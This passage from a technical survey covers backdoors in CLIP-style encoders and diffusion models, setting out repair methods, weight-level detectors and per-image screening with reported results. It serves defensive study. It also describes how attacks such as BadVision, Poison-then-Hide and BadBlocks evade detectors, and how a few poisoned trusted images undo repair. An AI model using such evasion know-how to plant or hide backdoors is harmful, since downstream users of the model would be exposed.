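| Average clean accuracy | 56.6 / 55.1 | 55.0 / 52.5 | 53.0 / 49.6 | 58.0 / 51.8 | 59.9 / 54.0 |

Before repair, clean accuracy averaged 60.9% on ViT-B/32 and 57.3% on ResNet-50. GARD was the only method to bring every attack's success rate below 1%. On ResNet-50, PAR brought every attack's success rate to 2.5% or lower, but it reduced clean accuracy by nearly eight points.

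GARD and InverTune have an advantage in the accuracy comparison because both trained on images from ImageNet, which the test also uses. GARD even paired its images with captions of the form "a photo of a [class name]". In the ablation, fine-tuning on these images with the CLIP loss alone raised accuracy by about two points, which partly offsets the drop caused by the other losses.

In a retrieval test, GARD used 20,000 CC3M pairs instead and lowered the share of correct results by two to eight points. InverTune lowered it by less than one point for five of the six attacks. Both methods still defended well, except that InverTune again failed against BadVision. PAR had reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 19.6% in classification on the same encoder, but left it at 99.3% in retrieval.

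Wang and colleagues also reran the comparison on ViT-B/32 with the same 20,000 ImageNet images for every method. Plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR now left ASRs of at least 77% for the colored patch, BadCLIP and BadVision. InverTune's ASRs changed little, at 4.2% for BadCLIP and 52.2% for BadVision. The rerun shows that GARD's advantage doesn't come from better data. But it may exaggerate how much the older methods depend on having many pairs, because ten passes over 20,000 images contain a twenty-fifth as many training steps as ten passes over 500,000.

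GARD's own authors ran all these tests, including two against attackers who know the method. Independent results would be especially useful because the same repairs have performed very differently in different hands. Both groups used 500,000 pairs for CleanCLIP and PAR and 50,000 images for InverTune, with these ASRs for BadCLIP:

| Repair and encoder | Tests by InverTune's authors | Tests by GARD's authors |
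|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 20.0% |
| PAR, ViT-B/32 | 76.4% | 19.6% |
| PAR, ResNet-50 | 17.8% | 2.5% |
| InverTune, ViT-B/32 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| InverTune, ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 6.1% |

The older methods did better in the GARD tests, so those tests don't make every competitor look worse. But InverTune left far more of the backdoor in the GARD tests than in its own paper's tests. Because results vary this much between tests, it is safer to rely on large gaps, such as the one on BadVision, than on whether a method leaves 1% or 5%.

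### Time and trusted data

On one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, GARD took 43 minutes, InverTune 93, PAR 148 and CleanCLIP 215. Sun and colleagues report about two hours for InverTune. GARD is faster only because it uses fewer images. It takes about five times as long per image as CleanCLIP because of its repeated searches.

It can't use many fewer than 20,000, however. With the number of passes unchanged, Wang and colleagues measured the following ASRs on ViT-B/32:

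| Trusted images | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 87.6% |
| 5,000 | 3.8% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.8% | 0.63% |

A smaller set also meant fewer training steps, so longer training might help defenders who have little data. The images don't have to include the attacker's target class. When Wang and colleagues left out all 20 pictures of it, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 0.03%.

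GARD is very sensitive to poison in the trusted set. Wang and colleagues added images with the BadCLIP trigger, labeled as the attacker's class, to the 20,000 clean ones. One such image raised the ASR after repair from 0.8% to 19%, two raised it to 69%, and 20 raised it to 99%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so checking it would not have revealed the poison. The CLIP loss probably reinforces the backdoor each time one of these images is used in training, and GARD also treats the image's corrupted embedding as the correct one.

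If an attacker controls 0.01% of the web data, a random sample of 20,000 images would contain two poisoned ones on average, which would make it unsafe for this repair. Reviewers could check all 20,000 by hand in about 56 hours, at ten seconds per image. They could reject images like the ones in this test without seeing the trigger, because the labels were wrong.

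## Deciding whether a downloaded encoder has a backdoor

Repair can lower a clean model's accuracy, by about five points with PAR, so it is useful to check a downloaded encoder for a backdoor before repairing it. Model-level detectors try to do this using the weights and a small number of images or prompts, without the training data or an example of the trigger.

### Why scanners for classifiers don't transfer

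Neural Cleanse is a standard scanner for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target.

An encoder has no fixed classes to scan, and the attacker may have chosen any image or caption as the target. Training a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scanning that instead is unreliable, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They backdoored a small encoder so that triggered images got nearly the same embedding as a picture of the digit 1, then trained three classifiers on it. The scanner Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, above its threshold of 2. The classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects scored only 1.49 and 1.23,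 because neither had a class for the target.

Another kind of scanner learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. One such method needs 4,096 example models. Feng and colleagues give a figure of 48 hours per encoder, so producing that many one after another would take about 22 years.

### DECREE: searching for a small pattern

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, whatever the target. In a clean encoder, 1,024 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and adding a patch raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

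DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes different images embed alike. As in InverTune, a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ turn an image $x$ into a changed image $\tilde x$. For a batch of $N$ images and an encoder $f$, the problem is

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(\tilde x_p), f(\tilde x_q)\big) > 0.99$$

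The score is the size of the mask divided by the largest possible size, so it is roughly the share of the image that the pattern replaces. DECREE flags an encoder if the score is below 0.1. The pattern it finds is usually smaller than the real trigger. For example, a trigger patch covering 19% of the image gave a score of 0.049.

Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored:

| Encoders | Backdoored ones flagged | Clean ones flagged |
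|---|---|---|
| Small encoders trained on CIFAR-10 | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| Encoders trained on ImageNet | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with an image as the target | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with captions as the target | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The last row is closest to web-scale poisoning, where planted pairs link a trigger to captions. Feng and colleagues attribute the three misses to using several captions as targets, which spreads the triggered images out more. They also selected strong backdoors for the test, so the results provide little evidence about weak ones.

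A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. Fifty unlabeled images worked about as well as 1,000, and they didn't have to come from the pretraining data.

### Triggers that DECREE misses

DECREE works much less well against triggers spread over the whole image. Feng and colleagues found that encoders hardly learned two such triggers, which made the gap seem less serious. But in their test of CTRL, a published attack that also uses a spread-out trigger, the score was about 0.23, well above the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), six small encoders with a nearly invisible trigger scored between 0.15 and 0.39.

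Detection can also fail on large encoders. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduced BadVision and tested it on a large CLIP vision transformer and the even larger EVA encoder. DECREE detected patch backdoors in both, but the encoders backdoored with BadVision scored 0.220 (CLIP) and 0.498 (EVA), close to the scores of clean encoders, even though the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

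The trigger's spread across the whole image may not be the only reason BadVision evades DECREE. A mask can be faint everywhere, so a faint pattern over the whole image could in principle get a low score too. Liu and Zhang also trained the encoder to ignore other perturbations that make embeddings alike, and DECREE searches for such perturbations. When Feng and colleagues tried to evade DECREE, their own detector, with a patch trigger, the score rose to 0.14, but attack success fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. BadVision evaded DECREE without such a loss.

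*SSL-Cleanse* (2023) describes another detector that needs no labels and reports tests on 1,200 encoders. Like DECREE, the detector searches for a trigger that acts on the embeddings.

### Assimilation in text encoders

DECREE examines only image encoders, but an attacker can also put the trigger in the text. Searching for a trigger phrase is difficult because words can't be adjusted gradually, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with their length. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, a detector that avoids this problem by searching for an embedding instead of a phrase.

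A text encoder computes an embedding for each token in a prompt. In a backdoored encoder, a trigger makes all these embeddings similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation. They attribute it to the encoder's attention shifting to the trigger, which suppresses the meaning of the other words.

AMDET inserts an adjustable vector $v$ at the start of each prompt $P$ and minimizes

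$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(f_i(P_v), f_j(P_v)\big) + \lambda\cos\big(f(P), f(P_v)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(f(P_v), f_0(P_v)\big)$$

summed over the prompts. Here $P_v$ is the prompt with the vector, $f_i$ is the embedding of its $i$-th token out of $n$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term makes the tokens alike, and the second moves the result away from the prompt's original meaning. The third looks for behavior that differs from $f_0$, an earlier model that the defender trusts.

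The search also succeeds on some clean models. In OpenAI's official CLIP, Wang and colleagues found a vector that made an image generator produce nearly identical pictures whatever else the prompt contained. They call it a natural backdoor feature and compare it to the adversarial perturbations found in ordinary image models. An attacker may not be able to use it as a trigger, because the vector may not correspond to any text that a person could type. Wang and colleagues had no access to the training data and assume that nobody planted the vector.

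To separate such features from planted backdoors, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the solution. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor and an irregular surface around a natural one. AMDET flags a model only if at least 80% of the measured curvatures are positive and the vector has the expected effect on nearly all test prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones, all of which they had fine-tuned themselves. Half the models were clean, so their precision figures imply these false-alarm rates:

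| Text encoder | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP, a version for long captions | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP, trained with a different loss | 79% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate may be higher than this. In the tests that compared settings, the final settings gave a precision of only 75.7%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 31% if half of those models were clean too.

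Each scan used 4,000 prompts and took about five and a half minutes on average on an RTX 4090. The prompts could come from a public collection or a language model, but AMDET found no backdoors without the trusted earlier model. It therefore suits checkpoints fine-tuned from a known model, but it can't vet a model pretrained from scratch on poisoned web data, because no clean earlier version exists. AMDET also doesn't scan for image triggers or for backdoors in the other parts of a diffusion model.

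### CLIP-Inspector: checking a finished classifier

A backdoor can also be outside both encoders. In one form of prompt tuning, a small added network adjusts the class prompts for each image while the encoders stay fixed. A company that does the tuning for a customer can plant a backdoor in this network, and a scan of the encoders would not detect it.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, check the whole classifier instead. This brings back the list of classes that DECREE had to do without. For each candidate class $c$, their method looks for a faint perturbation $\delta$ that makes a set $D$ of unrelated images look like that class:

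$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$. If the model has a backdoor, the search for the attacker's class reaches a low loss quickly and yields a perturbation that also works on new images. CLIP-Inspector combines the two signs into one score per class and flags the model if any class is more than two standard deviations above the average. Because the perturbation covers the whole image, the method can find triggers that a search for small patches would miss.

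The test of CLIP-Inspector covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. One of the attacks is called BadCLIP, but it is not the BadCLIP attack used to test the repair methods. CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones, and identified the right target class in 37 cases. The errors occurred on datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose classes the classifiers often confused. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same task, did no better than guessing.

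The detector needs about 1,000 unlabeled images, which can show subjects unrelated to the classifier's classes. With only 100, the reconstructed triggers became much weaker. Checking 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100 GPU, so 1,000 classes could take up to 20 hours. Jindal and colleagues always included the attacker's class among the candidates, but someone who scans a general-purpose encoder must guess which classes to include and may leave out the attacker's.

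They also detected all three backdoors they tested in CLIP's image encoder, but three models are too few to estimate a detection rate. They did not test triggers made of ordinary objects or scenes.

### How far to trust the verdict

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few checkpoints have backdoors. Suppose that 1% of downloaded models do, and that the detectors perform as well as in their own papers:

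| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms | Flagged models that really have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 99% | 2% | 36% |
| AMDET, on CLIP | 91% | 13% | 7% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 95% | 10% | 9% |

CLIP-Inspector's false-alarm rate is especially uncertain. It raised one false alarm among ten clean models, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Its threshold also looks too low. If the scores of 50 classes were independent and normally distributed, about two thirds of clean models would have at least one class above the threshold. Another rule may explain why only one of the ten clean models was flagged. In one test, Jindal and colleagues disregard a score because the reconstructed trigger works less than half the time.

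Testing more clean encoders would give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, but large ones are scarce. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean encoders and no false alarms. Feng and colleagues made their CLIP encoders by fine-tuning a downloaded one, so their results don't show how much independently trained models vary. That variation can be large. In Liu and Zhang's test, the clean encoders' DECREE scores were about 0.2 for CLIP and 0.5 for EVA. Raising DECREE's threshold enough to catch BadVision on CLIP would probably flag clean CLIP models too.

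It is also hard to know which models are clean. A public OpenCLIP model has a birthday-cake shortcut that works like a backdoor, although probably nobody planned it. Flagging this model as attacked would probably be a mistake, but the shortcut is still a weakness that anyone who knows of it could exploit.

A negative result is evidence against only the kinds of backdoor that the detector can find. If an attacker used a trigger like BadVision's, a negative result from DECREE is almost no evidence that the encoder is clean. The backdoor may also be inactive at the time of the scan. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built encoders whose backdoor becomes active only after the user fine-tunes them on clean data. DECREE flagged none of five such encoders before fine-tuning and none of five afterward. An adapted version of CLIP-Inspector flagged all five CLIP models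 that Jin and colleagues gave it.

### After a positive verdict

If the checkpoint is supposed to be a copy of a well-known model, the user can compare its hash with the original publisher's or download the original. Otherwise, a second scan with different images and a different detector can help rule out a false alarm. The user can also test whether the reconstructed trigger works on new images and whether it has the same effect on a related model from another source.

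A user who has to keep the model can repair it, for instance with GARD or by fine-tuning it with the reconstructed trigger. Jindal and colleagues added their reconstructed triggers to correctly labeled images and fine-tuned the classifiers on these images. This reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% without lowering accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced the attack success rate only to 64.6%.

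The user should test the model again after any fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues treated their backdoored encoders with MIMIC, a repair method that learns from a clean reference encoder, attack success fell below 4%. After further fine-tuning on clean data, attack success rose in every case, to as much as 47%.

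## Catching triggered images when the model is in use

Some users can't repair a suspect model, for example because they can reach it only through another company's interface, which returns embeddings but not weights. Others can't accept the loss of accuracy that repair brings. Both groups can still screen each incoming image and reject or clean the ones that seem to contain a trigger. Screening may also help against unplanned shortcuts, such as the birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found.

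Several detectors for ordinary image classifiers alter an image repeatedly and check how the prediction changes. STRIP lays other pictures over the image, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo applies distortions such as blur and fog. These methods do not use the captions, which a CLIP model also needs to make its prediction.

### BDetCLIP: changing the descriptions

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, leave the image alone and change the text. Their method appeared in its final form in 2025 as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*. It works as follows:

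1. Before deployment, a language model writes several accurate descriptions of each class. For a goldfish, they mention its color, fins and scales. The defender averages their text embeddings to get $d_c$ for class $c$.
2. The defender also makes an altered description, which names the class and then adds an unrelated sentence of at most ten words, for example about sunlight on a city street. Its embedding is $r_c$.
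3. For each incoming image, the defender computes the embedding $z^I$ and compares it with both texts for every class:

$$\Omega = \sum_{c}\big[\cos(z^I, d_c) - \cos(z^I, r_c)\big]$$

4. If $\Omega$ is below a threshold, the image probably contains a trigger. The threshold is the lowest score in a small set of clean images.

A clean picture of a dog has much in common with a description of fur and paws, and less with a text that drifts off to a city street. In a triggered picture, the trigger largely determines the embedding, so these details make little difference. Here is an invented example with three classes, in which the attacker's class is "banana":

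| Class | Clean dog: accurate | Clean dog: altered | Change | Triggered dog: accurate | Triggered dog: altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Banana | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Sum ($\Omega$) | | | 0.15 | | | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.10, BDetCLIP accepts the clean picture and flags the triggered one.

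Niu and colleagues tested BDetCLIP mainly on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which they had backdoored with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. Averaged over four patch and overlay attacks, its AUC was between 94.6% and 97.5%, depending on the attacker's target class. TeCo reached 88% to 95%, SCALE-UP about 72% to 74%, and STRIP did worse than random guessing. BDetCLIP processed 50,000 images in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours.

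The altered sentence has to be short. With a single accurate description per class, the AUC for one overlay attack was 89% when the unrelated text had at most 10 words, but 64% when it could have up to 30. Long unrelated text weakens the effect of the class name, so the similarity falls for triggered images too.

BadCLIP's optimized trigger is much harder to detect, with an AUC of 69.4%. In this one case, an attempted repair with CleanCLIP made screening more effective, raising the AUC to 90.9%, even though the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

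### Shallow matches with the target caption

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, compare an image with its predicted caption and with rewordings of that caption. They found that a clean image lies close to all of these texts, while a triggered image lies close to the attacker's caption but farther from its rewordings. They call the latter a shallow match.

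Their method is called Subspace Detection. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, it has five steps:

1. Let the model choose a caption for the image.
2. Paraphrase the caption, translate it and write it in other fonts, then embed all the versions.
3. Fit a low-dimensional subspace to these embeddings.
4. Sample points $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in the subspace that lie beyond the rewordings, as seen from the original caption, but still have roughly the same cosine similarity to it as the rewordings do.
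5. Compute the average distance from the image embedding to these points, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold set on clean images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z^I - s_i\rVert \ge \tau'$$

Moving away from the original caption in step 4 widens the gap between clean and triggered images. Sampling in the opposite direction lowered the AUC for the warping trigger from 93% to 25%.

Across seven attacks on a ResNet-50 model, Papernotes reports average AUCs of 92.2% on ImageNet, 85.8% on artistic renditions of its classes and 87.3% on sketches. Paraphrases alone reached 68.6% on ImageNet. These averages aren't directly comparable with BDetCLIP's main results, which didn't include BadCLIP.

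The attacker's captions probably affect how shallow the match is. When Niu and colleagues classified triggered images with their detailed descriptions instead of "a photo of" captions, most attacks still succeeded more than 75% of the time, down from 97% or more. An attacker who plants captions with many different wordings might strengthen the match.

### Masking parts of the image

Covering parts of an image can also reveal a trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 256 squares and covers them one after another in random order. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered image's embedding hardly changes until enough of the trigger is covered, and then jumps.

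BackdoorIDS uses about the first 192 images in this sequence, because later ones have lost too much content. It measures the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, multiplies it by 50 for CLIP models, and uses the result as the radius for a clustering algorithm. If the algorithm finds more than one cluster, BackdoorIDS flags the image. The method needs no clean images, text encoder or training.

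CLIPGuard goes further and tries to remove the trigger so that the application can still use the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe four stages:

1. Cover each cell of a grid in turn and measure how far the embedding moves. If $e_0$ is the original embedding and $e_i$ the one with cell $i$ covered, the distance is $\Delta_i = \lVert e_i - e_0\rVert$.
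2. Use Segment Anything, a general image-segmentation model, to outline objects and patches in the cells with large distances.
3. Repaint each outlined region $s$ and measure how far the embedding moves ($\Delta e_s$) and how much the similarity to the top predicted captions falls ($\Delta \mathrm{Sim}_s$). If the weighted sum $\alpha\,\Delta e_s + \beta\,\Delta \mathrm{Sim}_s$ exceeds a threshold, treat the region as a trigger.
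4. Combine the repainted versions of all such regions into one image and pass it to CLIP. An image generator does the repainting for large pictures, and a simpler method fills in small ones from the surrounding pixels.

In its best result, CLIPGuard lowered the success rate of a clean-label attack from 98.7% to 1.05%, but clean accuracy also fell from 89.1% to 82.0%. Across seven attacks and two datasets, the attack success rate with CLIPGuard was between 1% and 6%. Against misleading words printed on the image, CLIPGuard reduced attack success from 95% to 5% on the smaller images. But an application that has to read signs or labels could lose the text it needs.

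Both datasets have only ten classes, so a model can still classify a somewhat distorted image correctly. Distortion is more likely to cause errors when a model chooses among 1,000 classes or searches a large collection. The attacker also poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning images in most tests, and at least 5% in all of them. The rarer poison in web-scale data may create weaker backdoors, in which case covering the trigger would move the embedding less.

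The comparison with repair methods is also doubtful. For an attack labeled "physical" on the ImageNet subset, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates without a defense, after CleanCLIP and after PAR. All three are identical to those that Singh and colleagues reported for their striped patch, although Singh and colleagues used a different encoder and all 1,000 classes. The accuracy on the subset without a defense, about 58%, is typical of CLIP on all of ImageNet but surprisingly low for ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

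### Finding the affected parts of the encoder

A user who has the weights can look inside the encoder while it processes an image. He and colleagues split CLIP's image representation into the contributions of its components. Leaving aside fixed terms, one can write

$$z^I = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is that of the layer's multi-layer perceptron. The attention heads affected by a backdoor are concentrated in the last layer. Some heads in that layer keep their normal roles, such as representing color or location.

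The defender can therefore detect the affected heads, correct their contributions and add everything up again, without changing the weights. The defender can also reject any image with too many affected heads. Both options work better against patches than against whole-image triggers, whose effects are spread over the perceptrons of several late layers.

### What screening adds to each query

The methods differ greatly in how often they have to run the encoder:

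| Method | Access and preparation | Extra work per image | Reported time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings, some clean images | Comparison with two stored texts per class | 0.004 s, including the encoder |
| Subspace Detection | Image and text embeddings, some clean images | Comparison with sampled text embeddings | Not reported |
| BackdoorIDS | Image embeddings | About 190 more embeddings, clustering | 0.2 s |
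| CLIPGuard | Image and text embeddings, segmentation and repainting models | 64 more embeddings on an 8-by-8 grid, then segmentation and repainting | 0.16 s (small images) or 0.95 s |
| Component analysis | Weights and internal activations | Analysis of each component's contribution | Not reported |

BDetCLIP adds almost no computation because the application needs the image embedding anyway. Writing both kinds of description for 101 types of food with GPT-4 cost $2.50, and descriptions from open models worked about as well. The text computations in Subspace Detection depend only on the predicted caption, so a defender could do them in advance for a fixed list of classes.

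For someone who pays for each embedding, BackdoorIDS would multiply the bill by about 190. The added time matters less when the encoder is part of a larger system. With LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, BackdoorIDS took 3.2 seconds per image, while LLaVA took 9.9 seconds to answer.

CLIPGuard's running time rose from 0.95 to 8 seconds on the larger pictures when it searched the whole image instead of only the suspicious cells, without lowering the attack success rate. Its thresholds depend on the dataset, so a defender would probably need some clean images to set them, although Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the method requires none.

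### False alarms when attacks are rare

Niu and colleagues put triggers on 30% of their test images, and Huang, Li and colleagues put them on 5%. In an ordinary service, the share is likely to be far smaller, so nearly all the images a detector flags may be clean.

Against BadCLIP on a vision transformer, BackdoorIDS caught 95.8% of the triggered images but also flagged 25.8% of the clean ones. Two competing methods, PatchProcessing and *DeDe* (2024), did worse. PatchProcessing shuffles and removes parts of the image to see whether the prediction changes. *DeDe* trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings and flags the images it reconstructs badly.

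Suppose 100 of a million incoming images contain a trigger. The first three rows of the table use the rates from that test. The last two are for a hypothetical detector with an AUC of 95%, whose scores for clean and triggered images follow normal distributions of equal width.

| Detector | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PatchProcessing | 83 | 268,000 |
| DeDe | 55 | 280,000 |
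| BackdoorIDS | 96 | 258,000 |
| AUC of 95%, 1% false alarms | 50 | 10,000 |
| AUC of 95%, 0.1% false alarms | 22 | 1,000 |

At ten seconds per image, reviewing what BackdoorIDS flags would take more than 700 hours. Rejecting those images automatically would make the service much worse. When Huang, Li and colleagues counted every flagged clean image as an error, clean accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. They also report that calculating the initial distance from more than five embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero while catching more triggered images than the competing methods. For most applications, that would be a better choice than their default.

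BDetCLIP's threshold rule is much stricter. If the defender sets the threshold at the lowest score among $n$ clean images, a new clean image from the same source falls below it with probability $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 images. But Niu and colleagues report only the AUC, which doesn't show how many triggered images the rule would catch. The last row of the table suggests that it could catch fewer than half of them, even with an AUC of 95%. The false-alarm rate could also change if users later send different kinds of pictures, such as sketches.

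Missed images matter more when an attacker can keep trying. About 4% of BadCLIP's triggered images still succeeded with BackdoorIDS in place. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who submitted 25 images would have a 65% chance of at least one success. A service can reduce this risk by limiting or blocking accounts whose images it flags repeatedly.

### Whole-image triggers and attacks without a trigger

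Triggers that cover the whole image aren't necessarily harder to detect. BDetCLIP had an AUC of at least 93% for the dirty-label overlay with each of the three target classes. BackdoorIDS caught 97% of the images with BadVision's faint, optimized trigger, while DeDe caught only 7%. BackdoorIDS doesn't depend on where the trigger is, because masking enough of the image eventually disables an overlay too.

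CLIPGuard reduced the success rate of a semi-transparent overlay to about 6% on both datasets, even though it should have more difficulty when no single region contains the trigger. Repainting several regions may have weakened the overlay enough, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not explain why a local repair works here. They also did not test BadVision.

Screening images doesn't help if the backdoor is in the text encoder. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) tested one such attack by pairing clean and poisoned encoders. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with the poisoned text encoder, even when the image encoder was clean, and 0.1% of the time with a clean text encoder. A defender would have to screen the text instead, as some defenses for image generators screen prompts.

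Targeted poisoning leaves nothing unusual in the image. In one test, *ToxicTextCLIP* linked 24 unaltered photographs to randomly chosen classes by planting 35 captions for each. Covering parts of such a photograph won't reveal a trigger, because the model has learned to misclassify the photograph as a whole. BDetCLIP or Subspace Detection might still detect that the photograph matches the false class only superficially, but the attacks in their main tests all use triggers. A user who knows which photographs an attacker might target can check in advance how the model classifies them.

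## Detecting backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits the prompt remains. To train one, builders mix each image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases. A denoising network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, $t$ and the caption. Generation runs in reverse, often over about 50 steps, and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in nearly all the tests below, runs this process on a compressed version of the image. A text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding per token, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network determine which tokens influence which parts of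 the picture.

A backdoor can be in the text encoder, the denoising network or an add-on module. The usual add-on is a LoRA, a small set of weight changes that teaches a model a new style or subject. In a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based (cited in Liu and Zhang, 2026, *TokenScanner*).

The trigger is usually a word, phrase or unusual character in the prompt. In IBA, the attack that *Trigger without Trace* (2025) introduced, it is a sentence structure. The attacks that researchers use most often to test detectors differ in how the backdoor gets into the model:

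| Attack | How the attacker inserts the backdoor | Part that changes |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Fine-tuning on poisoned pairs | Denoising network |
| VillanDiffusion | Fine-tuning on poisoned data | Mainly the denoising network |
| Personalization attack | Fine-tuning on a few images of the wrong subject | Denoising network or one word's embedding |
| Rickrolling, IBA | Fine-tuning the text encoder to match the attacker's text | Text encoder |
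| EvilEdit | Editing weights directly, without data | Cross-attention layers |
| MasqLoRA | Training a malicious add-on | LoRA |

BadT2I and VillanDiffusion come closest to simulating poisoned web data, but both fine-tune an already trained model. None of the tests below uses an image generator trained from scratch on a web-scale dataset with a few planted image-text pairs, so the results apply mainly to downloaded models.

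A detector can examine a checkpoint for backdoors before anyone uses it, or examine a prompt to decide whether it activates one. A prompt detector can't show that a checkpoint is free of backdoors, because it can only detect a backdoor when someone enters the trigger.

### Trigger words that dominate the attention maps

Cross-attention produces a map for each token of the image areas that the token influences. In a prompt about a dog and a car, the maps for "dog" and "car" normally highlight different areas. *T2IShield* (2024) found that a trigger makes the maps of all tokens look alike and called this the assimilation phenomenon. AMDET, the scanner for text encoders, relies on a similar effect in token embeddings.

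T2IShield has two tests. The simpler one, FTT, averages each token's map over the denoising steps and the network's layers and measures how much the tokens differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar M\rVert_F$$

Here $M_i$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map of all $L$ tokens, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. FTT flags a prompt if $F$ is below a threshold. The other test, CDA, compares the maps' covariance matrices to find subtler similarities.

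*BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) exploits the averaging. The attack fine-tunes a few blocks near the end of the denoising network on poisoned data and freezes the rest, changing only 18 million of 1,066 million parameters. The frozen blocks still produce normal attention maps, which dilute the abnormal ones in the average. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, FTT detected 94% to 97% of triggered prompts in the original Rickrolling attack but only 9% to 11% in the version combined with BadBlocks. The combined attack still succeeded about 98% of the time.

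A defender could score each block separately instead of averaging, but Wu and colleagues tested only the averaged version. The attack also requires control over which weights get updated during training, so an attacker who can only plant image-text pairs can't use it. When poison made up less than 10% of the fine-tuning data, the quality of the attacker's images dropped.

Chew and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found no assimilation in backdoor attacks that use Textual Inversion, a personalization method that learns a new embedding for a word. They proposed disrupting triggers by changing the prompt, such as by replacing "car" with "automobile". This blocks many triggers without detecting them, but *Trigger without Trace* reports that it greatly lowers the quality of images from clean prompts.

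### Images that stay too similar, and neurons that react too strongly

UFID detects triggers using only the generated images. It creates several variants of a prompt, generates an image from each and compares every pair. If the images are unusually similar, the original prompt probably contains a trigger.

UFID works when the trigger always produces the same picture, as in VillanDiffusion. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, measured an AUC of 99.9% for UFID against that attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4. BadT2I can instead replace one object or add a patch while the rest of the picture varies normally. UFID's AUC against it was 28.7%, so triggered prompts usually gave less similar images than clean ones.

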